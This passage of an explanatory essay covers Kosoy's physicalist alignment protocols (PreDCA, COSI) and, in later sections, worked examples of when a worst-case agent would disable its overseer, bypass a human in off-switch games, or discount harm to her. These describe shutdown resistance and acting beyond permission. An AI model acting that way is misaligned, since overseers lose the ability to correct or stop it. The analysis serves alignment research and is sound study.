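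With three or more players, some of them can form a coalition. In one of Gabor's examples, each of three players names a partner, and two who name each other do well at the expense of the third. In a version with made-up payoffs, each partner gets 3 and the third player gets 0, while everyone gets 2.5 if no pair forms. Players who start with high demands all aim for 3 until two of them succeed. If each is equally likely to be left out, each averages 2, less than the 2.5 they would get if they never paired up. In the same way, two AI agents and their overseer could settle on an arrangement that excludes the overseer.

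Kosoy reviewed Gabor's article, admitting that the review is "hardly impartial". Kosoy places the interaction between an AI and its user at the core of the alignment problem and calls haggling a potentially important step, but adds that "the jury is still very much out".

### Programs inside a physical world

A haggling agent still pursues its own payoff. Kosoy's main proposal is to make the human the source of that payoff, so the agent has to find that human in its model of the world. Standard theoretical agents are badly suited to this because their hypotheses are about their own actions and observations. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. A physicist would find it absurd that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, but if the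 AI describes everything in terms of pixels, that hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the truth. Standard agents also can't reason about anything that happened before they existed, including who built them.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, replace these hypotheses with descriptions of the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. If its code isn't running anywhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

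Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the output of every program. The agent can be unsure about the outputs because it hasn't had time to compute them all. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform identifies which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical world would be different were the program's output different. Suppose a program controls when the barriers at a level crossing are lowered. If its output changed, the barriers would move at a different time, so the universe is running it. Changing the output of a program that nobody has ever used would make no such difference.

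Kosoy says this test needs sets of distributions. If each hypothesis were a single ordinary distribution, the test would find that more or less every program is always running.

In a 2022 critique of Kosoy's proposal, Martín Soto found a problem with the test. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, another searches for a proof that there isn't one, and exactly one of them will succeed. A computer that runs only the first program also contains information about the second program's output, because each result implies the other. The test would therefore count both programs as running. Soto concluded that the test detects which outputs the universe contains information about, which isn't quite the same as detecting which programs are running.

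Kosoy accepts part of this and holds that a program known to be equivalent to an uploaded human is also an uploaded human. Soto then imagined replacing the second program with a simulation of a person who gets an electric shock if the first program finds a contradiction, and whose scream is the output. He asked whether the test would find a suffering person wherever someone ran the first program. Kosoy said it wouldn't, because a person produces many outputs besides that one scream, and a computer searching for contradictions has no information about the rest. Soto accepted this answer, which is a good one for anything as complex as a person, though the test may still confuse simpler programs.

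### Precursors and what they want

Kosoy's 2022 protocol, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), uses these tools to find the user. In a retrospective on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment, and said that it depends critically on the physicalist theory.

An agent H is a precursor of the AI under a given hypothesis if H could have followed some policy that would have kept the AI's code from running. The scientist who switched the AI on is a precursor because she could have left it off. The definition also includes her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth in time.

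This definition's test has no clear result if a hypothesis states that the scientist switched the AI on, because supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave her choice open. The definition stops the AI from creating a convenient user, because anything whose existence depends on the AI's own behaviour can't be a precursor.

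The AI also has to decide which programs are agents and what they are trying to achieve. For a program G and a utility function U, Kosoy's score is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr over π of [ U(π) ≥ U(G's own policy) ]

Here π is a policy drawn at random, and U(π) is the utility that would result if G followed it. If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G's own, g is 10. The AI then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The utility function with the highest g − K(U) is the best guess at the program's goal. If even the highest value is low, the program is only weakly an agent.

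The penalty prevents a trivial answer. Suppose a shopper chooses between two pieces of fruit 20 times and always takes the riper one, which is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. One utility function rewards her exact sequence of lefts and rights, and another rewards getting the riper fruit. Each is fully satisfied by only one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences, so both have a g of 20. But writing out the sequence takes about 20 bits, while describing a preference for ripe fruit takes perhaps 6. Subtracting these lengths from g gives 0 and 14, which makes the second explanation 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as probable.

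A commenter on another summary of PreDCA worried that the trivial answer might return once a person has made enough choices. Suppose a complete description of the shopper's brain takes 1,000 bits (a real one would take vastly more), and that she makes 2,000 choices and picks the less ripe fruit a fifth of the time. If random policies are uniformly distributed, the preference for ripe fruit has a g of about 560. A utility function that rewards behaving exactly like her brain has a g of 2,000. After the penalty, that leaves 1,000, which is still higher, so the AI would conclude that she wants to keep making the same mistakes.

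This happens because the uniform distribution makes every long sequence equally surprising. Under a distribution that gives simpler policies higher probability, a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The brain-copying function therefore scores at most about 1,000 before the penalty and nothing after it. Kosoy's 2023 measure of agency excludes such functions in much the same way.

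Inferring what an imperfect agent wants remains hard. Kosoy suspects that any such agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous. Even for ideal agents, Kosoy's conjecture that behaviour nearly determines the utility function turned out to be false as first stated, though other versions may be true. Kosoy answers the objection that humans have no utility function by arguing that most irrational behaviour comes from limited thinking time, error or noise, and that people who learn of their own irrationality usually try to correct it.

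### Choosing the user and discarding suspicious worlds

Many precursors are not people the AI should serve. The most dangerous ones appear in hypotheses where the AI's world is a simulation run by another intelligence. The simulator could have chosen not to run the AI, so it is a precursor, and the AI might adopt its goals. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy considers giving an AI an "atheist prior" that rules out simulations, but thinks this might be very difficult in practice.

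PreDCA originally dealt with simulators by having the AI classify the precursors under each hypothesis as benign (humans), irrelevant (such as animals and earlier AI systems) or malign. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. It could base the classification on how intelligent a precursor is, how much computing power it has and how well it fits a rough model of the human brain. Kosoy listed this step among the proposal's main weaknesses because it requires knowledge from outside computer science and there was no concrete plan for carrying it out.

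The AI identifies its user by how quickly the two can affect each other. It supposes that it takes a random action and calculates how much another agent's observations would reveal about that action. It also calculates how much its own observations would reveal about a random action by the other agent. The user is the precursor for whom this loop closes soonest. Suppose the scientist sees the AI's messages on her screen within one second, and a camera shows the AI her reaction two seconds later. Her loop takes three seconds, while the loop for a director who answers a daily report takes at least a day, and distant aliens have no loop of any practical length.

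The AI then acts on the user's inferred utility function. It considers only the user as she was before the AI could affect her, so it can't make its task easier by changing what she wants. She also sends the AI no reward signal that it could tamper with. Since the theory treats the user as a program, the AI can in principle work out what she would have done in situations she never faced.

Soto worried that such an AI would lock in the quirks of present-day people along with their considered values. Kosoy doesn't regard lock-in as a meaningful concern, because if people now want later generations to be free to revise their values, that wish is part of their utility function. This argument holds only if the AI infers the wish correctly. Kosoy concedes that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to the user only as far as the user's inferred goals require.

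### A simulator in the user's place

In later versions, the AI counts every agent whose loop is shorter than some threshold as a user, instead of just taking the nearest agent, and discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one. Kosoy also came to believe that the AI didn't need the model of human cognition or the separate filter for malign precursors.

Soto asked whether a simulator could still get itself chosen as the user. It could read the AI's outputs before the simulated scientist does and respond with tiny changes to the simulated world. Its loop would then be faster than hers, so the original rule would choose the simulator. With a one-minute threshold, the simulator and the scientist both qualify, so the AI discards the hypothesis.

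The simulator would have to push the scientist past the threshold to be the only user. Kosoy argued that it can't, because the simulation has to match everything the AI observes. If the AI sees her react within three seconds, a world where she takes more than a minute contradicts the evidence. Soto replied that the simulator might introduce small delays in places the AI can't observe precisely, such as parts of her brain. Kosoy answered that small delays would leave her well inside the threshold.

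Kosoy raised a better option for the simulator in the same exchange. It could simulate the human user so crudely that she looks right to the AI but doesn't register as an agent. The AI would then count only the simulator as a user. Kosoy tentatively suggests counting coarsely simulated agents too, or showing that any simulation of her crude enough to save effort but good enough to fool the AI must still be an agent with similar goals. Neither has been worked out mathematically yet, so this is probably the weakest point in the defence.

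The threshold can also exclude the true hypothesis. If a colleague sits beside the scientist on the first day, the real world contains two users, so the AI discards the hypothesis that describes it. Kosoy therefore warns that the room mustn't contain other agents and that the cutoff for what counts as an agent must be right. Otherwise, the result could be an AI version of *The Fly*, the horror story in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.

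Soto's broadest worry was that the AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, and that removing every possible attack from it may be as hard as the original alignment problem. Kosoy replied that cryptographers face an equally vast space of attacks and still have protocols that withstand all of them, provided certain assumptions hold. Soto accepted that the number of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. But cryptographers have proofs, and Kosoy has yet to prove the hoped-for theorem.

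Another objection was that a practical search procedure would need clever shortcuts, where an unwanted optimiser could hide instead of in a hypothesis. Kosoy proposed using only an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis. This again makes the protocol's safety depend on mathematics that nobody has worked out.

### From PreDCA to superimitation

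By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and it has since become Computational Superimitation, or COSI. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals more effectively. Ordinary methods for learning goals from behaviour are usually designed only to match the person observed. Kosoy's AI would do better than its user, mainly by running computations faster than she can, or ones she can't run at all.

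*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also defines an AI as aligned if it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can start from her beliefs and still learn far more than she has. If it started from very different beliefs, it might come to accept a hypothesis that she would have rejected, such as one about a simulator.

Kosoy hopes to rule this out by proving an agreement conjecture. It states that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start from similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose a simulator builds a world to deceive the AI. The AI watches the user closely, so the simulation must include a detailed copy of her. She should then think it as likely as the AI does that they are in the simulation. Standard agents don't reach this agreement, because each gives its own viewpoint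 a special place in the universe.

The argument depends on the user being a physicalist agent herself, which Kosoy leaves open. In 2022 Kosoy also noted that the theorem might require the two agents to have similar utility functions already. The proof could then be circular, since the AI gets its utility function from the user it identifies.

Later versions also combine the hypotheses differently. In the simplest one, the AI takes the utility of whoever is the user under each hypothesis and averages these utilities, weighted by the prior. An optional further step has all these possible users bargain, with the simple version's result as the fallback if they disagree. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback, a rule known as Nash bargaining. Suppose one policy gives two possible users gains of 8 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The AI chooses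 the second because its product is larger (16 against 8), even though its sum is smaller (8 against 9).

Since 2023 Kosoy has reported a seemingly satisfactory fix for the monotonicity principle that Matolcsi criticised, but the protocol as a whole is still an informal design. The essay *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* expresses concern that few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hope that its developers won't decide by themselves that it is ready. Kosoy, replying also for the research group CORAL, hopes eventually to build a superintelligence on COSI or a successor, but only after much more theory and tests on scaled-down models, and only if projects that refused to pause were about to produce unaligned superintelligence. Kosoy also said the group would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work, but would not wait for an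 academic consensus.

### When Murphy chooses the user's values

Even an AI that has found the right person may be unsure what she wants. If a single law covers several readings of her wishes, the one Murphy picks depends partly on how each utility function is scaled. That scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every number in a utility function by 3 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, yet doing so can change which reading Murphy picks.

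Suppose the scientist cares about either speed or accuracy, and the AI has two plans.

| Plan | Utility if she wants speed | Utility if she wants accuracy | Worst case | Worst case with the accuracy column tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI chooses B with the first set of numbers and A with the second, although both sets describe the same two possible people. A designer who lets Murphy choose the utility function therefore has to put the utility functions on a common scale first, and no fact about the user determines that scale. Kosoy's original outline of PreDCA says only that the AI should normalise the utility functions somehow.

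Nash bargaining avoids this difficulty by multiplying each plan's gains over the fallback. If the fallback is worth 2 under each reading, plan A gains 6 and 1, while plan B gains 3 and 3, so B wins by 9 to 6. Tripling the accuracy numbers triples both products, so B still wins, by 27 to 18. PreDCA also limits what Murphy can choose, because the AI infers a utility function under each hypothesis and weights the hypotheses by its prior.

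A reader who replied to Dearnaley's question about value learning raised a different problem. The utility function that makes an agent behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent plans for the worst case, the right utilities may look strange to the people whose values they are supposed to express. This would make it harder for people to check what an AI has learned about their values.

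For example, suppose the scientist is considering a new method whose chance of success lies between 0.2 and 0.8. She values success at 10, failure at 0 and the safe alternative at 4. She treats the chance as one half, so the new method is worth 5 to her and she wants the AI to try it. A maximin agent with the same utilities uses the lowest chance, 0.2, so it values the method at 2 and chooses the safe alternative. To make it try the method, a designer would have to set the value of success above 20. Anyone who checked that value against her real preferences would think it was a mistake.

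Dearnaley expected the numbers to make sense once the AI had made good progress, because matching a person's preferences over gambles requires a utility function that differs from hers only in its zero point and its unit. That is true if the AI and the person evaluate gambles in the same way, which they do here only when the odds are known. If the chance of success is known to be exactly 0.3, the new method is worth 3 to the scientist and she would rather play safe, but the inflated figure leads the agent to value it at 6.3 and go ahead.

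Kosoy's definition of alignment offers a solution because it has the AI use the scientist's beliefs as well as her goals. If success is still worth 10, an agent that adopted her even odds would try the method when the chance of success is vague and reject it when the chance is 0.3. But it would no longer plan for the worst case within the vague range, so she would lose the guarantee that maximin provides.

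## When a worst-case agent would disable its overseer

An agent that is unsure what its overseer will do might remove her before she can act. The argument that a maximin agent will do so has three premises. The overseer might stop the agent, which would leave it worse off. The agent plans for the worst case, which includes her stopping it. Removing her would improve that worst case. If all three are true, the agent removes her, even if she has treated it well so far.

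Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much a shutdown would cost the agent and on what it would risk by acting against her.

### An agent that is sure of its goal

In a constructed example, an agent knows exactly what its task is worth. Finishing the task pays 6 and a shutdown pays 0. The overseer shuts the agent down with a probability of up to 0.9, so leaving her in place guarantees only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The agent can also try to disable her oversight, at a cost of 1. If the attempt works, the agent finishes the task and keeps 5, and if it fails, the agent gets −10. With a failure probability of f, the attempt is worth

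5(1 − f) − 10f = 5 − 15f

The agent disables the overseer if f is at most 0.2, because doing so guarantees 2, but not if f might be as high as 0.5, because disabling her then guarantees only −2.5. The break-even upper bound on f is about 0.29, and it falls quickly as the overseer becomes less likely to intervene.

| Highest chance of a shutdown | Guarantee if the agent leaves her in place | It disables her only if the chance of failure stays below |
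|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | Never |

Ambiguity can make a maximin agent either more or less likely to disable its overseer. Suppose f, the chance that the attempt fails, is known to be 0.2, but the chance of a shutdown could be anything from 0 to 0.9. A Bayesian agent using the midpoint of that range expects 3.3 from leaving her in place and 2 from disabling her, so it does nothing. The maximin agent plans for a 0.9 chance of a shutdown and disables her. Now suppose the chance of a shutdown is known to be 0.9, and f could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The Bayesian agent, again using the midpoint, values the attempt at 1.25 and goes ahead, while the maximin agent plans for f = 0.5 and holds back. A maximin agent is therefore most dangerous when it is very unsure whether its overseer will shut it down but has a good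 estimate of its chances of defeating her.

The designer can also split the uncertainty about the overseer between two laws and give each a weight. Suppose the first law allows a shutdown probability of at most 0.1, the second allows up to 0.9, and f is at most 0.2 under both. The agent then disables the overseer only if the second law's weight is above about 71%.

An overseer may also protect the agent's work. Suppose that without her, accidents could ruin the task half the time. Successfully disabling her is then worth only 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 in the worst case. With f at most 0.2, the attempt guarantees only 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so the agent doesn't try to disable her. If nobody has ever disabled her, Cohen and Hutter's theorem on unprecedented events implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of their type probably won't do so.

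The most direct way to weaken the argument is to raise the agent's payoff from being shut down. If a shutdown were worth 4 to the agent instead of 0, leaving the overseer in place would guarantee 4.2, and the agent would disable her only if f were sure to stay below about 0.05. But if the designer set the payoff above 6, the agent would want her to shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes Elliott Thornley's proof of this dilemma. An agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

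The proposed solution gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task. The agent first compares its options by how well they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No task, however valuable, can justify ignoring an order to shut down. If the agent instead added the two values, it would choose a task worth 6 over obedience worth 5. The value of shutting down also has to depend on what the human has ordered. Otherwise, the agent would have an incentive to shut down when nobody had asked it to.

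Lexical priority could make a maximin agent extremely timid. Suppose one plan completes the task and guarantees a 99.9998% chance of obeying any shutdown order, while another abandons the task and guarantees 99.9999%. The agent would choose the second. A designer would probably have to treat such small differences as ties, which would again let the agent trade a little obedience for a better result.

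### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to keep its overseer, because her decision to stop it may show that its plan was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this idea. A robot wants whatever its human wants, but it doesn't know how much a certain action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can defer by proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

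Let U be the action's value to her. If she is rational, she allows the action exactly when U isn't negative. Deferring then gives the robot the benefit of good actions without the harm of bad ones. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

The first quantity is what the robot would lose on average by always switching itself off, and the second is what it would lose on average by always acting. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan gains something by asking.

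The result changes when the robot plans for the worst and the human makes mistakes. In a constructed example, U lies between −10 and 6. The Bayesian robot in the table treats every value in that range as equally likely.

| Option | Bayesian, flawless human | Bayesian, human errs 20% of the time | Maximin, human errs up to 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 | −10 |
| Defer | 1.13 | 0.28 | −4 |
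| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian robot defers at an error rate of 20% and would keep deferring up to about 26%. The maximin robot switches itself off, neither resisting the human nor ever doing anything for her, because the action might be worth −10 and she might wrongly allow it 40% of the time.

Better human judgement wouldn't solve this problem. If the human never erred, deferring would have a worst case of 0, the same as switching off, so the maximin robot would be indifferent between the two. The incentive to defer that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found comes from averaging over good and bad cases. A robot that looks only at the worst value of U sees no benefit in letting the human tell those cases apart.

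The incentive to defer returns if the robot knows something about how often the action is good. Suppose U is either 6 or −10, and the chance that it is 6 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the human errs at most 10% of the time, deferring guarantees 0.3 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.92, so the robot defers. An infra-Bayesian designer can also treat the two values of U as separate laws with equal weight. Deferring then beats switching off as long as the human errs less than 37.5% of the time.

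A maximin robot may bypass the human when it is sure its action is good. If the action's value U lies between 1 and 6, acting at once guarantees 1, while deferring to someone who may err 40% of the time guarantees only 0.6. The robot therefore acts without asking, even though it is very unsure how much the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot that knows U exactly, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational.

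They also show that the value of deferring depends on how the robot models her. If it treats her as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning that might strike its power supply, her decision is independent of U. Deferring then yields an average of acting and switching off, so it never beats the better of the two. Deferring can be even worse for a maximin robot. If its law leaves her decisions entirely open, Murphy can have her allow every bad action and block every good one, so deferring has the same worst case as acting at once. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that are robust to a class of human policies, which is close to the problem a maximin robot faces.

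### Human error and private information

People make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which helps a worst-case agent more than the constant error rate above suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more errors. With β at 2, she allows an action worth −10 less than 1% of the time. The worst case for a deferring robot is now an action worth about −2.6, which she allows often enough to cost 0.56 on average. The maximin robot still prefers to switch itself off, but a bonus of 0.6 for asking would be enough to change its choice. With a constant error rate of up to 40%, the bonus would have to exceed 4.

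When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term raises the incentive to defer when the robot is uncertain about the goal and the human's judgement is responsive. The second is the expected utility that her corrections would lose if they were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. Designers can strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot more uncertain, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is also less useful.

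Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small rate of human error can make an assistant stop deferring. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice, which it believes is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if she never errs. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth points out that the designer then has to give the assistant a good prior, which may be as hard as specifying its goal correctly.

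Worst-case planning makes this assistant less likely to bypass Alice. Suppose up to 2% of her answers are misleading. The worst case is −10 if the assistant books at once, −0.2 if it asks, and 0 if it does nothing. The maximin assistant therefore does nothing, whereas the Bayesian assistant would ignore Alice. But Neth also warns that agents with imprecise beliefs, or a special concern for the worst outcome, may avoid learning what people want. Even an agent that values information might not defer, because an agent that defers can no longer hear a refusal and carry on anyway.

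*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however the human's irrationality is distributed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this analysis treats an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, which is exactly what Murphy would do in her place. A Bayesian robot that gives such a human a probability of 0.2 acts as if she made mistakes 20% of the time, but a maximin robot that can't rule her out has to plan as if it were dealing with her.

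In their own model, the human sends the robot a list of her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate what she values. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty often did. In another version, the human can't tell two options apart if their values are too close, so deferring has a set of possible payoffs instead of one. A cautious robot defers only if the lowest payoff in the set is at least as good as its best alternative, while a hopeful one uses the highest payoff for the comparison. The cautious comparison, which resembles maximin, makes it harder to justify deferring.

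Even a flawless human may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The assistant sees whether the code is legacy or modern, and the human sees which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

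| Human's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the pair's average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So under the best plan, the assistant sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

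Maximin doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the assistant still knows that the two kinds of code are equally likely but has no idea which system the human has. Always asking guarantees 0, since she may have version 1.0. Running legacy code unasked and asking about modern code guarantees 1.5, so the maximin assistant also bypasses her on legacy code. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. Otherwise, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less.

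Deference can also fail when the agent can learn about its goal from something other than the human's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) includes this condition, following a warning by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Such an agent might disable its off switch, find out whether its plan is good, and only then decide whether to act. Suppose an action is worth 6 under one law and −10 under another, the two laws are weighted equally, and disabling the switch always works but reduces the payoff by 1. Disabling the switch and then learning the truth is worth ½ × 6 − 1 = 2. Deferring to a human who may err 20% of the time is worth only 1.4, so the agent disables the switch. If the human errs at most 10% of the time, deferring is worth 2.2, so the agent leaves the switch on.

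### Harm in a world that is already terrible

Under the monotonicity principle in one version of infra-Bayesian theory, an agent acts as if no event had negative value. It therefore might not count harm to people against a plan to disable its overseer, even if it cares about them. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy described the principle roughly as "the more computations the universe runs, the better". The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and creating another world that never interacts with this one can't make things worse, even if that world is full of misery.

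Matolcsi derives the principle from two assumptions. The first is that the badness of perfect copies of the same suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies. In Matolcsi's example, a computer simulates a person in pain and calculates each step twice to check it, which hardly seems to double the harm. The second is that the agent expects the worst of everything it hasn't observed, and it can't rule out that the inside of every quark holds countless copies of every possible torment.

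Such an agent is offered a deal in which it tortures a new person for a hundred years and a child gets an ice cream. Suppose the badness of the torture grows as the square root of the number of copies of it, and the ice cream is worth 0.01. The first copy would add 1 to the badness, but if a million already exist, one more adds about 0.0005. The agent doesn't assume that identical ice creams exist elsewhere, because that would be good news, so it counts the full 0.01 and accepts the deal.

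The same reasoning could remove a penalty for hurting an overseer. In the example of the agent that is sure of its goal, suppose the designer subtracts 5 if the agent hurts her while disabling her oversight. With a failure probability of at most 0.2, the penalty lowers the agent's guarantee from 2 to −3, so it leaves her alone. But if it assumes that countless copies of her already suffer the same injury, the penalty shrinks to almost nothing and the agent goes ahead. It would still count any good experiences she lost, since it doesn't assume that copies of those exist, so a monotonic agent can have a strong reason not to kill her but almost no reason to avoid hurting her.

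Kosoy agrees that the principle is a serious problem but argues that it follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. The physicalist theory includes that assumption because it gives the mathematics convenient properties, which Kosoy suspected were important for learning but had not shown to be necessary. Kosoy has also sometimes considered accepting the principle, because an agent that created suffering would be using resources it could have used to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposes this reasoning, and it does seem a weak safeguard for an overseer, because hurting her might use very few resources or even save some.

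Matolcsi notes that the problem would disappear if each copy of the torture counted as much as the first. The agent would then lose 1 by accepting the deal, however many copies it imagined elsewhere. But this would require substantial changes to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which relies on treating running an experience twice as no different from running it once. Matolcsi adds that an ordinary agent that suspects the universe is very large would still refuse the deal, because it has no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

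Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a repair, with mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. The original bridge transform, which determines which programs a universe is running, always leaves open the possibility that every program is running. Murphy can choose that possibility whenever it makes things worse. The new "conservative" transform starts only from the possibilities in which the universe settles as few computational facts as the hypothesis permits. Roughly, a program counts as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be. A hypothesis can now rule out torture inside the quarks. Under that hypothesis, the new victim would be the first, the torture would add the full loss of 1, and the agent would refuse the deal.

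Under the repair, ruling something out can create a new possibility, which normally shouldn't happen. If the agent knows nothing about a program's output or how it relates to the physical world, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the designer then narrows the hypothesis by fixing the output at 1, the transform implies that the program is running, which it had previously excluded. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory a bigger gap, because nobody has yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents. Kosoy adds that even under the new version, an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one isn't. The agent's confidence that the quarks are empty would therefore have to come from its prior.

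A commenter on Matolcsi's argument objected more broadly that an agent that assumes the worst would readily do horrible things, since they would always seem better than what would happen otherwise. The reply in the same discussion was that the agent soon learns that some things aren't maximally horrible. It sees that the chair in the room is intact, infers that some law keeps it intact, and has no reason to break it. The same applies to an unharmed overseer. Suppose her welfare is worth 5 to the agent, and the agent gives a weight of 40% to a law under which she stays well if left alone. Under the agent's other law she may come to harm anyway, so hurting her doesn't make the worst case any worse. Hurting her then lowers the agent's worst-case expected value by 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it won't hurt her for a gain smaller than 2.

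The answer doesn't cover things that no law protects. The agent is indifferent to destroying those things, so people have little protection if it has even a slight reason to harm them.

### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states should assume the worst of one another. In 1950 John Herz named the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The others respond in kind, and all may end up in greater danger even if nobody wanted a war. An agent and an overseer can get into a similar position if each guards against what the other might do.

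In a constructed example, each side either shows restraint or strikes first. If both show restraint, each gets 8. If only one strikes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 2. The worst case is 0 for restraint and 2 for striking, so two maximin players who know nothing about each other both strike and get 2 each, although both would have preferred mutual restraint to any other outcome.

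John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) defends something close to this reasoning. Mearsheimer argues that a great power should gain as much power as it can, because states can hurt each other, no higher authority protects them, and none can be certain of another's intentions now or in the future. Stephen Brooks had already objected in 1997 that realists who argue this way treat any possibility of conflict as decisive, when a state should also consider how probable it is. In the example, if the other side strikes with probability q, restraint is worth 8 − 8q and striking is worth 5 − 3q, so restraint is better whenever q is below 0.6. A maximin agent that has learned a law keeping q below 0.6 will also show restraint, so worst-case planning leads to war only if the agent can't rule out a high probability of attack.

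Charles Glaser and others have argued that arming can be the riskier choice because it provokes opponents. If q could be as high as 0.7, restraint guarantees 2.4 and striking guarantees 2.9, so the agent strikes. But if preparing to strike would alarm the overseer and raise the maximum q to 0.9, striking guarantees only 2.3, so the agent holds back. An agent that ignores the overseer's reaction will underestimate the danger of moving against her.

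An overseer can also provoke the agent into disabling her by being more cautious. In the example of the agent that is sure of its goal, suppose she shuts it down at most half the time and an attempt to disable her fails at most 20% of the time. Leaving her in place guarantees the agent 3 and disabling her guarantees it 2, so it leaves her alone. Suppose she then assumes the worst about the agent and becomes willing to shut it down up to 90% of the time. Leaving her in place now guarantees only 0.6, so the agent disables her, unless the same precaution also makes her much harder to disable.

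Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Unlike states, an overseer may be able to inspect the agent and choose what it stands to lose. If her strike were a recoverable pause that left the agent with 3 instead of 0, restraint would guarantee 3 and striking would still guarantee 2. The maximin agent would then choose restraint even if it knew nothing about her intentions.

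## Concealment and randomness as best play against an adversary

An agent that never acts against its overseer might still hide things from her, or lie to her at times she can't predict. In games of pure conflict, secrecy and unpredictability can both be part of the best strategy. Whether a maximin agent has the same reasons to use them depends on what its adversary knows and when the adversary has to act.

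### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

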